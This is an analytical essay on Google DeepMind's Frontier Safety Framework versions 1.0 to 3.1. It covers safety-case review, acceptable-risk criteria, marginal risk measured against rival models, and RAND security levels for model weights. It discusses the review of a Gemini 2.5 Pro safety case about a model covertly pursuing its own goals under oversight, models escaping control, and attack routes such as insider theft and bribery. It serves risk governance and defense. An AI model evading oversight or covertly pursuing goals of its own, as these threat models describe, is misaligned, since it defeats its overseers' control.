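The Framework does not require Google to publish a safety case or have anyone outside the company review it. Staff may involve outside experts "as needed". Google also aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. But if reviewers had mistakenly accepted the safeguards, they would consider the risk mitigated, so this provision would not expose the mistake.

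One argument for internal review is that insiders can see more and can ask about anything unclear. Barrett and colleagues had limited contact with Google DeepMind when they reviewed its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. They could not tell whether the "model" in the argument included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not establish whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release the model or was only a research exercise. The case concerned misalignment rather than misuse, but outside reviewers of a misuse case would face similar difficulties.

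The review took six people three months, working about one day a week, which would be a long delay for a product launch. But the same team could have finished in about three weeks working full-time.

Perhaps the best reason not to publish a CBRN safety case in full is that it would be useful to attackers. To be convincing, it would have to describe the requests that got through, the attacks that nearly worked and the scenarios that worried the experts most.

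The objection to relying on internal review is that people are bad at finding faults in their own arguments, especially when a fault would delay a product. Barrett and colleagues cite confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. They praised the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case as unusually explicit but found a serious gap in it. Its argument depended on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which would mean that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. This premise was supported by a short paragraph comparing AI systems to employees.

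The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a bad code deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single change made with privileged access caused the damage without any need for stealth.

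These examples do not refute the safety case outright, because Google DeepMind might say that neither accident was severe enough to count. Knight Capital's loss, for instance, was below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers used for severe financial harm. But the safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to set their own threshold. A reader from outside the company was well placed to notice the missing definition, because insiders may share an unwritten understanding of the term.

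Access, speed and confidentiality are good reasons for Google to keep the final decision, but weaker reasons to have no outside check. The company could give a few reviewers the full safety case and test results under a confidentiality agreement, have them start while staff were still improving the safeguards, and publish only their conclusions. This would take some time and carry some risk of leaks. Under version 3.1, Google decides each time whether to do this.

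## The test for deployment safeguards: risk at an acceptable level

The approval rule in version 2.0 required only that the reviewers find the safety case "adequate". In version 3.0, Google DeepMind added that it would consider safeguards adequate if the evidence suggested that "the increase in likelihood of severe harm" had fallen to an acceptable level. The rule in version 3.1 is nearly the same but refers to the increase in likelihood of "harm from the proposed external deployment".

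Since version 3.0, the evidence in a safety case has had to bear on how likely harm is. This is an improvement on version 2.0, under which a reviewer could have approved a safety case for being thorough and well organized. But neither version specifies how much risk is acceptable. The definition is therefore circular, because safeguards are adequate when the remaining risk is acceptable, and the reviewers decide whether it is.

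In the earlier example, a model without safeguards would add nine expected deaths a year. Safeguards that removed 90% of the added risk would reduce that to 0.9. Even if staff proved this beyond doubt, the reviewers could not tell from the Framework whether to approve the release.

The rule also refers only to likelihood, while the CBRN threshold that triggers the review refers to expected harm. Suppose a model made a severe attack no more likely but helped the attackers kill 50,000 people instead of 10,000. This would greatly increase expected harm. Reviewers would presumably object to releasing the model, and the consequences of misuse are among the factors they may consider, but the approval rule does not clearly cover this case.

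### Where a value could come from

The glossary in version 3.1 suggests one way to avoid this circularity. Google DeepMind writes there that residual risk should fall within acceptable levels "as determined by the T/CCLs", meaning the TCLs and CCLs. The company already treats a model that reaches no threshold as acceptable, so safeguards might be sufficient if they make a model that has reached a threshold no riskier than one that hasn't. For CBRN, the safeguarded model would have to add less expected harm than the "severe scale" in the CCL.

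This rule would be sensible if the thresholds were numerical, but the Framework puts no number on "severe". Safeguards that brought a model's risk just below the CCL would also leave it above the TCL, at a level the company calls "significant", and reviewers would still have to judge whether that was acceptable. The Framework automatically accepts risk only below the TCL, and Google DeepMind does not say that safeguards must reduce it that far.

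An explicit value for acceptable risk would look like the risk thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which typically combine a probability with an amount of harm, such as a number of deaths. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that organizations that follow established risk standards choose their criteria for acceptable risk before they measure the risk. Google DeepMind would have done this with version 1.0's robustness target, but its reviewers can now decide what is acceptable after they have seen the results.

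*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to state a limit on acceptable risk. Without one, a company defines acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, which makes the standard hard for outsiders to examine. A stated limit also lets outsiders notice if the company later weakens it. Google DeepMind is not unusual in lacking one, as all twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The Frontier Model Forum quotes similar language from other companies. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

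A company has a respectable reason not to choose the number itself. The Frontier Model Forum considers the acceptable level of risk a question about society's values, which developers cannot settle alone and which needs public discussion. A laboratory that announced how many expected deaths it would tolerate each year would be answering that question for everyone. But a company that omits the number still decides how much risk to accept each time its governance function approves a model at a CCL, and people outside the company do not find out what the level was.

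### The factors in the assessment

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind lists five factors that an assessment of misuse risk could take into account.

| Factor | How it might affect a decision about a CBRN-capable model |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness of the safeguards | High refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks may show that attackers are unlikely to get through |
| Likelihood and consequences of misuse | The risk is higher if the model could gain abilities after the assessment, or if attackers could disable the safeguards |
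| Scope of the deployment | A small private release may carry much less risk than a public one |
| Other publicly available models | The release is less likely to add risk if another company's model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards |
| Past incidents | Frequent attempts at misuse call for stronger safeguards, and rare attempts allow weaker ones |

The framework gives the factors no weights, but this doesn't matter if staff estimate the risk numerically, because the arithmetic then determines how much each factor, such as "scope", counts. Suppose the safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attackers. A public release that draws 500 attackers a year would lead to about five successful attacks a year, whereas a private release that draws one attacker every ten years would lead to about one every thousand years. The same safeguards would leave 5,000 times as much risk with the public release.

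Some developers and outside researchers have begun to build numerical models of this kind, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and the example from Clymer and colleagues is one. Staff can vary each assumption in such a model to see which ones change the result most. If the result depends mainly on a guess about the number of attackers, for example, reviewers know to question that guess.

Weights matter much more if the reviewers discuss the factors instead of modeling them numerically. One reviewer might be impressed that the safeguards stop 99% of attackers, and another might worry that the release is public. Both would be applying the Framework correctly, and nothing in it would settle their disagreement. The Framework allows either method. Google DeepMind mentions "expert-driven estimates" of some quantities, which suggests numerical modeling, but it also wants safeguards assessed "holistically".

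The past-incidents factor needs particular care for rare disasters. When the first model reaches a CCL, there are no data on how people misuse models at that level. Even later, a period without incidents is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a successful attack were 1 in 20 each year, there would still be an 86% chance of none in three years. Attempts may also be rare because strong safeguards discourage attackers, in which case relaxing the safeguards would remove that deterrent.

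### Balancing safety with innovation

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 both include a note on judging whether safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. It calls proportionality central to the decision and says safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

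Proportionality can mean that greater dangers need stronger safeguards, which few people would dispute. Google DeepMind (2025) used the idea in this sense when it announced version 3.0 and described the Framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity".

The mention of innovation makes the drawbacks of safeguards relevant too. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also block some vaccine researchers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that systems tuned to catch more misuse often refuse harmless requests and respond more slowly. If an extra filter would stop one more attacker in 10,000 but turn away a tenth of all biologists, a company could reasonably decide not to use it.

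If reviewers weigh a model's benefits against its risks, there may be no fixed level of acceptable risk. They could approve a model that speeds up drug discovery and reject one that has little use, even if both leave the same expected harm. People similarly accept more risk from a cancer drug than from a cold remedy, and a rule that ignored benefits would forbid every release that added any risk.

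Google would be weighing its own benefits against other people's risks. It gains revenue and users from a release, and loses some of them if the safeguards are too strict, while most victims of an attack would have had no part in the decision. The note does not specify how much usefulness would justify how much harm, so an outsider could not tell whether Google had given too much weight to the benefits of a launch. Google DeepMind could reduce this problem without putting a number on that tradeoff by requiring each safety case to list the safeguards that staff rejected as too burdensome and estimate how much risk each would have removed.

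### Whether version 3.1 is stricter

Version 3.1 removed "for example" from the conditions for accepting a model at a CCL. This made the deployment test only slightly stricter, because version 3.0 already prohibited external release until the reviewers had approved the safety case. Version 3.1 still bases the judgment on "considerations such as" the effectiveness of the safeguards, so reviewers can still rely on other considerations.

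The example of effective safeguards changed more. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind suggested that tests might show the risk was "substantially lower" than the risk from a model at the CCL without safeguards. In version 3.1, it suggested that tests might show attackers "are unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards".

The first example describes a relative improvement, while the second, newer one describes how well the safeguards perform. Suppose 90% of attackers could get CBRN help from a model without safeguards, and 45% could still get it with them. The risk would be substantially lower, but the model would not fit the new example because nearly half of the attackers would still succeed. The new wording is usually stricter, and it is a better measure because a large reduction can still leave a lot of risk if the model is very dangerous without safeguards.

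The standard is still loose. "Unlikely" has no numerical threshold, and it is unclear whether it applies to each attacker or to all of them together. If 300 people each have a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, each is unlikely to succeed, but there is a 95% chance that at least one will. The corresponding example for models that can speed up AI research uses "very unlikely" in both versions, so the misuse example is still weaker. Both examples only illustrate one factor that staff "could" consider.

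Another revision made the test clearer but not stricter. In the version 3.0 summary, the test was whether safeguards had brought the risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk", and one consideration was whether they had reduced it "to an acceptable level". Read literally, this meant reviewers had to know what was acceptable before they could decide what was appropriate. In the version 3.1 summary, the test is simply whether the risk is at an acceptable level, and the effectiveness of the safeguards is listed as a consideration. The phrase "proportionate to the risk" still appears elsewhere in the document.

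Version 3.1 changed the approval rule in two ways. Removing "severe" before "harm" tightened it, because reviewers now also have to consider the lesser harms that TCLs cover. Adding "from the proposed external deployment" may loosen it. Version 3.0 did not specify the baseline for the increase in likelihood. Version 3.1 implies that the baseline is a world in which Google does not release the model but other companies' models are still available. This is probably a clarification, since version 3.0 already listed other models as a factor, but it makes the comparison with rivals harder to avoid.

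### How much risk does another model add?

Marginal risk is the additional risk from a release, given what people can already use. In version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind reasons that if other models "are similarly capable and have few mitigations", its release probably adds little risk.

Google DeepMind defines the misuse CCLs by comparison with a world that lacks modern AI. During the review, it instead compares against a world that includes the riskiest models already available, and it may count a rival's release as a reason to approve. The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes these two baselines.

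The strength of this reason depends on which attackers could succeed with which models. Suppose another company's public model lets 20% of attackers succeed, and Google has a safer one that lets 5% succeed. Releasing the safer model can still make things worse, because the old model remains available and the release adds every attacker who could succeed with the new model but not with the old one.

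If attackers try both models and the outcomes are independent, the chance of failing with both is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, so 24% succeed. With five such newcomers, the chance of failing with all six models is 0.80 × 0.95⁵, or about 62%, and about 38% succeed. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| What attackers do | Success with one new model | Success with five new models |
|---|---|---|
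| They try every model, but anyone who beats a new one could already beat the old one | 20% | 20% |
| They try every model, and the outcomes are independent | 24% | 38% |
| They try every model, and each model lets different people succeed | 25% | 45% |
| They pick one model at random and give up if it refuses | 12.5% | 7.5% |

In the last row, releasing a safer model reduces the danger because it draws some attackers away from the weak one. That might happen with casual misuse, but someone determined to build a biological weapon is unlikely to give up after one refusal. For such people, the truth probably lies between the first two rows. The most skilled and patient attackers are likely to get past the safeguards on both models, so the outcomes overlap more than chance would predict, but the overlap is incomplete because models have different weaknesses.

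The percentages also assume a fixed group of attackers who know about every model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, sets out three conditions under which weaker safeguards on one of two equally capable models would add no misuse risk. Attackers must know about the model with weaker safeguards, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. Many people who have never heard of an obscure model know about Google's. An attacker who needs help with two difficult steps might get help with one from each model, and the result could then be worse than anything in the table.

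### The case for counting only what a release adds

Supporters of using marginal risk point out that it measures how much the deployment decision changes the risk. Google cannot withdraw a competitor's model. If everyone who could misuse Google's model can already do the same with another one, withholding Google's protects nobody. Stricter safeguards would then inconvenience vaccine researchers without preventing an attack.

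*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models whose weights anyone can download, and concludes that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a baseline fixed at, for example, 2023 would ignore changes in the threats people face and could hold back careful developers while careless ones continued. Williams and colleagues criticize comparisons with competitors, but still consider marginal risk a sensible approach in general.

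It is also easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are so rare that there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability, but testers can give two models the same requests and see which is easier to misuse. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparisons for a related problem, in which an organization wants to replace an existing process with an AI system but often lacks the correct answers needed to score either one. Replacement removes the old system's risk, however. If Google's model replaced the weak model in the illustration, success would fall from 20% to 5%, but a public release normally leaves the weak model in place.

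### The case against it

The main objection is that small additions accumulate, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". In the independent case above, the five newcomers add 4, 3.8, 3.6, 3.4 and 3.3 percentage points in turn. A reviewer who allowed any addition below five points would approve all of them, and the share of attackers who succeed would nearly double.

Risk grows even faster if the permitted increase is a percentage of the current level. If each release may raise the total by 10%, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily cause such exponential growth. It objects especially to open-weight developers comparing each release with their own previous one. Google DeepMind's example avoids that version of the problem because it refers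 to a "non-Google" model.

Williams and colleagues argue that when companies judge themselves against competitors, the least responsible developer effectively sets the baseline for the industry. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Stelling and colleagues also worry that such comparisons could let companies weaken their standards together.

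*marginal risk is bs*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, makes the moral objection. It imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Finding out that another laboratory is equally careless would obviously not excuse the first. This is persuasive, but it isn't really an argument against measuring marginal risk. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic in a given month is 1.99%, so the second adds almost a percentage point, and both would fail a careful marginal analysis. The example does show that the additional risk isn't small just because other risky actors exist. It is small only if the same harm is likely to happen anyway.

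The essay also estimated that, with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk would be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reader replied with a case in which each developer had an 80% chance of building a potentially lethal AI system and a 10% chance of having made it safe. Adding a third developer raised the chance of disaster only from 86.4% to 89.3%. The author conceded that the estimate was naive but noted that it was more accurate for smaller risks. The yearly chance of a CBRN catastrophe is presumably small, so the risk from another company's model does little to reduce the risk Google's model would add, unless the same attackers could use either model.

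This may be why Google DeepMind's factors for models that could speed up AI research or escape human control do not include the comparison with other models. A competitor's uncontrolled model would not make Google's safer. Williams and colleagues point out that two models, each with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, could double the risk, and that escaped models might make one another more dangerous.

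### What a fair comparison would require

Even where the comparison makes sense, it is difficult to make. Google would have to establish that the other model has the dangerous ability, that its safeguards are weaker, and that Google's release would therefore add little risk. Williams and colleagues note that developers struggle to determine whether even their own models have a dangerous ability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Comparing safeguards is harder still, because outsiders can test whether a model refuses a request but cannot see all of a company's monitoring. A mistake about either the ability or the safeguards could make Google's release look safer than it is, and competitive pressure makes such mistakes more likely.

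The comparison can also go out of date. If Google relied on a comparison with a weakly protected model, and that model's developer later fixed or withdrew it, Google's model could become the easiest to misuse. An open-weight model is a more durable baseline because its developer cannot recall it. Version 3.1 does not distinguish open-weight models from others or specifically require staff to repeat the comparison when the other model changes.

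The two sides disagree more about which consequences to count than about the principle. If marginal risk is supposed to measure everything a decision changes, it should include the effect on other companies, which may cite Google's release to justify their own. It should also include the chance that refusing to release a model would help persuade competitors or governments to raise standards. These effects are hard to estimate, but leaving them out amounts to assuming they are zero.

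A more practical way to limit accumulated risk is for reviewers to consider the total risk from all public models after a release, as well as the risk the release adds, and to become stricter as the total rises. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Version 3.1 requires neither. Reviewers could follow it through five releases, find each new model safer than one already on the market, and approve all five as the total risk rose from 20% to 38%.

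## Which security level is recommended for which capability

Google DeepMind lets its reviewers decide how much deployment risk is acceptable, but it publishes a recommended security level for model weights at each CCL. For a model at the CBRN threshold, it now recommends "Security level 2+". The number comes from RAND's scale of security levels.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), OC1 to OC5, according to the people, money and time behind an operation. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

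| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist tries common passwords at hundreds of companies |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A hacker sends employees a convincing fake login page and moves on if nobody falls for it |
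| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access | A disgruntled researcher copies the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and state powers such as intercepting communications | An intelligence agency gets its own recruit hired by the developer |
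| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | A state combines spies, secret software flaws and break-ins over several years |

To decide what each level requires, Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to attack model weights. They interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their views to estimate each class of attacker's chance of success against an average technology company. As a rule, a defense belongs in the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of carrying out the attack it prevents. For instance, bribery has at most a 20% chance of working for OC1 and OC2 attackers but a 60–80% chance for OC3 attackers, so defenses against it start at SL3. Success here means getting closer to the weights, and the attacker may still be several steps from stealing them.

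A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the matching attackers, but the scale attaches no percentage to that word.

Each level also has a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures a system at that level would have. At SL2, a company keeps its weights only on servers and pays outsiders to test its security. SL3 adds a program for detecting insider threats, software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, and two independent layers of security. SL4 raises the number of layers to four, and SL5 raises it to eight. The experts largely agreed about the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

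RAND (2024) concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has since proposed a design for SL5 facilities, which would use devices that let data flow in only one direction.

### Version 1.0 had its own scale

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework used a different set of security levels, numbered 0 to 4, and gave approximate RAND equivalents for levels 1 to 4.

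| Level in version 1.0 | Main protection | RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Standard measures such as multi-factor authentication | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models | About L3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can access raw weights alone, except for a business need | About L3 to L4 |
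| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers can reach the models only from tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | About L4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | People generally cannot access the weights at all, and special hardware protects them during use | About L5 |

The old level 2 was therefore stricter than RAND's SL2, despite the shared number. The equivalents are also uncertain because version 1.0 cites RAND's 2023 interim report, which may have defined its levels differently from the final report.

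As with deployment mitigations, Google DeepMind did not say which CCL required which security level. The one indirect link was that Deployment Level 2, the level with the robustness target, included Security Level 2 as part of its protection against misuse inside the company. A model that had to meet the robustness target would therefore also have needed security at about RAND L3 to L4.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind dropped this security requirement and recommended only RAND SL2 for CBRN and cyber. If the interim and final RAND scales are comparable, this lowered the standard. But the change is hard to call a broken promise, because version 1.0 had never assigned Deployment Level 2 to any capability.

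### The recommended levels since version 2.0

Version 2.0 was the first to recommend a security level for particular capabilities.

| Capability at the CCL | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyber autonomy | 2 | No separate CCL | No separate CCL |
| Harmful manipulation | No CCL | 2 | 2+ |
| Accelerating AI research | 3 | 3 | 3 |
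| Automating AI research | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Google DeepMind describes each level as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and says its own security may often be higher. It can also accept a lower level under some conditions, including ones that depend on other developers' security. A model that reached several CCLs would presumably need the highest level recommended for any of them.

Google DeepMind doesn't recommend security levels for the TCLs. Its summary of when risk is acceptable refers to a recommended security level for models at any misuse TCL or CCL, but the CBRN TCL doesn't have one. If a model reaches only that TCL, the company has to judge in some other way whether the model's security is adequate.

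### What Security Level 2+ adds

RAND has no level between SL2 and SL3, so Google DeepMind defined 2+ itself. Level 2+ adds measures to SL2 against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, and describes them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The extra measures may include a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs. The company may also search its own systems for intruders, keep an incident response team available at all hours, and have testers imitate well-resourced attackers. It may check training data for signs of tampering, which fits version 3.1's new aim of preventing unauthorized changes to a model. The RAND scale is a poor guide to preventing such changes because the report behind it deals only with theft.

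SL3 is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals, but Google DeepMind did not recommend level 3. The reason seems to be how much protection it wants against these attackers. According to a footnote, level 3 may include the 2+ measures plus others that "prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure, and prevent data exfiltration".

Suppose a researcher who works with the weights decides to sell them. At level 2+, a background check might have raised a concern, or the insider risk team might notice an unusual download. But a company could adopt every example that Google DeepMind lists for this level and still leave one trusted employee able to copy the weights. At level 3, the researcher might also need a colleague's approval to access the weights, and might be able to use them only through an interface that prevents copying. RAND considers it critical to reduce the number of people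 with access, harden the interfaces and build several layers of defense.

Level 2+ is also intended to protect only against non-state attackers, although the testers may imitate "advanced persistent threat" groups, a term that covers many government hackers. Nevo and colleagues estimate that an OC3 group has at most a 20% chance of planting a recruit in an average technology company, compared with 40–60% for a standard operation by a leading state agency and over 80% for a top-priority one. Fully automated AI research is the only capability in the Framework with a recommended level that is meant to stop state agencies like these.

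### Could the people who want CBRN help steal the weights?

Google DeepMind briefly explains each recommendation. For CBRN, it accepts that a leak of the model's weights could be highly damaging because some of these weapons are difficult to defend against. But the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources, and the company thinks they are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as an OC3 group.

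This argument was stronger in version 2.0, when the CCL concerned help for low-resourced actors. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind extended the CCL to medium-resourced actors without raising the recommended security level. Some medium-resourced actors may be close to OC3, a class that includes well-resourced terrorist organizations.

More seriously, the thief and the eventual user can be different people. A criminal group could steal the weights and sell copies, or an employee could post them online. Someone who could never have broken into Google would then have the model without its safeguards. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

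Using a stolen copy is also much cheaper than building a model. Nevo and colleagues put the cost of running a leading model at less than $5 per million tokens (about 750,000 words). They cite training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An OC3 group that spent $1 million on a theft could therefore get a model that cost almost 200 times as much to train, which is a good reason to steal it even if the group has no interest in weapons.

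Suppose low-resourced attackers have a 1% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and more capable groups have a 10% chance. If a fifth of the thefts by capable groups led to a public leak or a sale to someone dangerous, that route would add a risk of 2% a year, twice the risk of direct theft by the low-resourced attackers Google DeepMind has in mind.

The real figures could be much lower. An intelligence agency would probably keep a stolen model to itself, and a criminal gang might not want the attention a biological attack would bring. But Google DeepMind doesn't make this argument, or mention resale, when explaining its recommended CBRN level.

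Version 3.1 partly answers the objection, because criminals and insiders are probably the thieves most likely to sell or leak the weights. However, Google DeepMind's reason for the new level is almost word for word the old one, that the likely users are bad at stealing weights. That is a reason to stop at level 2, but it doesn't explain why the company went beyond level 2 or why it then stopped short of level 3.

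### Will defenses against cyberattacks adapt?

Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, so its CBRN argument wouldn't work for cyber. The company relies instead on defenders adapting. If AI can find and fix software flaws automatically, the damage from a stolen model may be limited, and the company concludes that higher security is "likely not warranted" given the harm to innovation. In version 2.0, it called the net harm from theft "relatively ambiguous" for the same reason.

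Defenders have an advantage here that they lack against a new virus, because a software fix can reach millions of computers quickly. But many organizations are slow to install fixes. RAND describes SamSam, a ransomware program that attacked outdated systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified between 2010 and 2012, and reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million. AI might shorten such delays, but it would also help attackers find outdated systems.

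Releasing a model gives both attackers and defenders access, with safeguards in place. If its weights are stolen, the thieves get a version without safeguards, and defenders who can already use the model through Google gain nothing. The possibility of better defense is therefore a stronger argument for releasing a cyber-capable model than for relaxing the security of its weights.

For harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind argues that harm would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. This is plausible, but the company calls its work on this risk exploratory, and a stolen model would remain available after people noticed the harm.

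### Why AI research gets higher levels

A model that speeds up AI research could help a thief build more powerful models, which might then reach the other CCLs. Google DeepMind therefore recommends level 3. It says it did not go higher because it expects the acceleration to come from models built into a company's systems and working practices, so a thief with only the weights would benefit less.

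Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of a research team. With enough computing power, a thief could use such a model to quickly develop abilities far beyond those in the other CCLs, which the company says could be catastrophic without an effective defense. It accepts that security at this level may substantially hinder innovation, but emphasizes that the whole field must adopt it.

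By this reasoning, level 4 may be too low. It is meant to stop a state agency's standard operations, with budgets of up to $10 million, and a model that could rapidly produce superhuman AI seems like an obvious target for a top-priority operation. Google DeepMind doesn't explain why it stopped at level 4, but one possible reason is that nobody knew how to achieve level 5 when it first made the recommendation.

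The levels also cover only the weights, although a rival could learn a lot from the methods used to train a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels for it. Some insights can be passed on in a brief conversation, so even strong protection for the weights would do little to stop an employee from explaining to a competitor how to make a similar model.

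### The cost of higher levels

Google DeepMind refers to innovation costs in its reasoning for most CCLs, but it doesn't estimate them. The RAND report gives some idea of them. At SL4, a company has to sacrifice significantly more productivity, convenience and efficiency than at lower levels. Some of the experts thought a company could not secure its weights without reducing the number of people who can access them to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Better interfaces could ease the conflict between security and productivity by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

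Security also takes time to build. Nevo and colleagues thought companies could take most of the urgent steps within about a year, but that critical defenses against the most capable attackers might take about five years. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says it may decide on specific mitigations when a model reaches a threshold. That may be early enough to add a filter or expand an insider risk team, but it would be too late to build a data center that isolates the weights from the outside world, unless the company had started work long before.

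### Goals without a checklist

Since version 2.0, Google DeepMind has used RAND's security goals and principles but not its benchmarks. "Level 3" in the Framework means security generally in line with SL3's aim of stopping crime syndicates and insiders. It doesn't mean that the company has taken the measures RAND lists for SL3.

There are good reasons not to treat RAND's benchmarks as a fixed list of requirements. RAND warns that they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and Google DeepMind quotes the warning. Attack methods change, and a company might find a better defense than the one listed. A fixed list can also distract a security team from weaknesses particular to its own systems.

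The disadvantage is that outsiders can check much less. An auditor could establish whether a company had two independent layers of security or an insider threat program, but would have to use judgment to decide whether it could "likely" stop a crime syndicate. Two companies could therefore claim the same level with very different protections. RAND created the scale partly to prevent this, by giving companies and policymakers a shared understanding of how security measures translate into actual security, so that the public would not have to depend on one team's idiosyncratic view.

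Testing can only partly replace a checklist. Google says that its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. But a realistic imitation of an OC3 attack could take ten people several months and cost up to $1 million, and a company would need to see 29 independent attempts fail to be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such attacks would succeed.

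In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, but noted that nobody states this publicly, so outsiders mostly have to guess. If the estimate is right, even SL3 may be a demanding goal for much of the industry.

Level 2+ is harder to check than RAND's own levels because it has no benchmark. Google DeepMind introduces its list of measures with "may include, for example", so the company could omit any of them and still claim to have reached the level.

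Apart from any duties under EU law, Google DeepMind currently judges for itself whether it has reached the security level it recommends. As with safety cases, it could let an outside auditor check its security in confidence and publish only the conclusion. It could keep the flexibility RAND allows by explaining to the auditor each way its defenses differ from the relevant benchmark. For 2+, it would first have to decide which of the examples for that level are requirements.

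## How security came to depend on what other developers do

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each CCL, but it can accept a model whose security falls short of that level. One reason it may give is that other developers protect similar models no better. The company introduced this idea in version 2.0 and made it part of its test for acceptable security in version 3.0.

### How the condition entered the Framework

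Version 1.0 of the framework did not make Google DeepMind's security depend on other developers' security. Other companies' practices mattered only for the lowest security level, which consisted of industry-standard controls. Google DeepMind promised to keep models from reaching a CCL without "appropriate" security. The promise had no escape clause, but it required little while no CCL had an assigned security level.

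When Google DeepMind did assign security levels, in version 2.0, it said that its own adoption of the Framework's protocols may depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". It called the safety of frontier AI a "global public good" and argued that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole field applies them. It asked readers to treat these protections as recommendations to the industry collectively.

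The argument for this reservation concerned only "certain mitigations", but the reservation covered all the protocols in the Framework, including capability tests and safety case reviews. A company can learn whether its own model is dangerous even if no competitor tests anything.

Google DeepMind wrote that its recommended security levels would work only if the entire field applied them, and would otherwise be "of limited social utility". It singled out level 4 as one the whole field had to adopt.

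In version 3.0, Google DeepMind kept these statements about security but dropped the sentence about what its adoption "may depend" on. It also made other developers' security relevant to accepting a model at a CCL. A model's security could now pass if it reached the recommended level or if the company "otherwise" considered it adequate, for example because it matched or exceeded that of other models "with similar capabilities or risk profiles".

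The old reservation was broad and did not specify what would follow if competitors lagged behind. The new condition covers only security, but it is specific enough that a company that has not reached its own recommended security level can use it to justify continuing to train a model.

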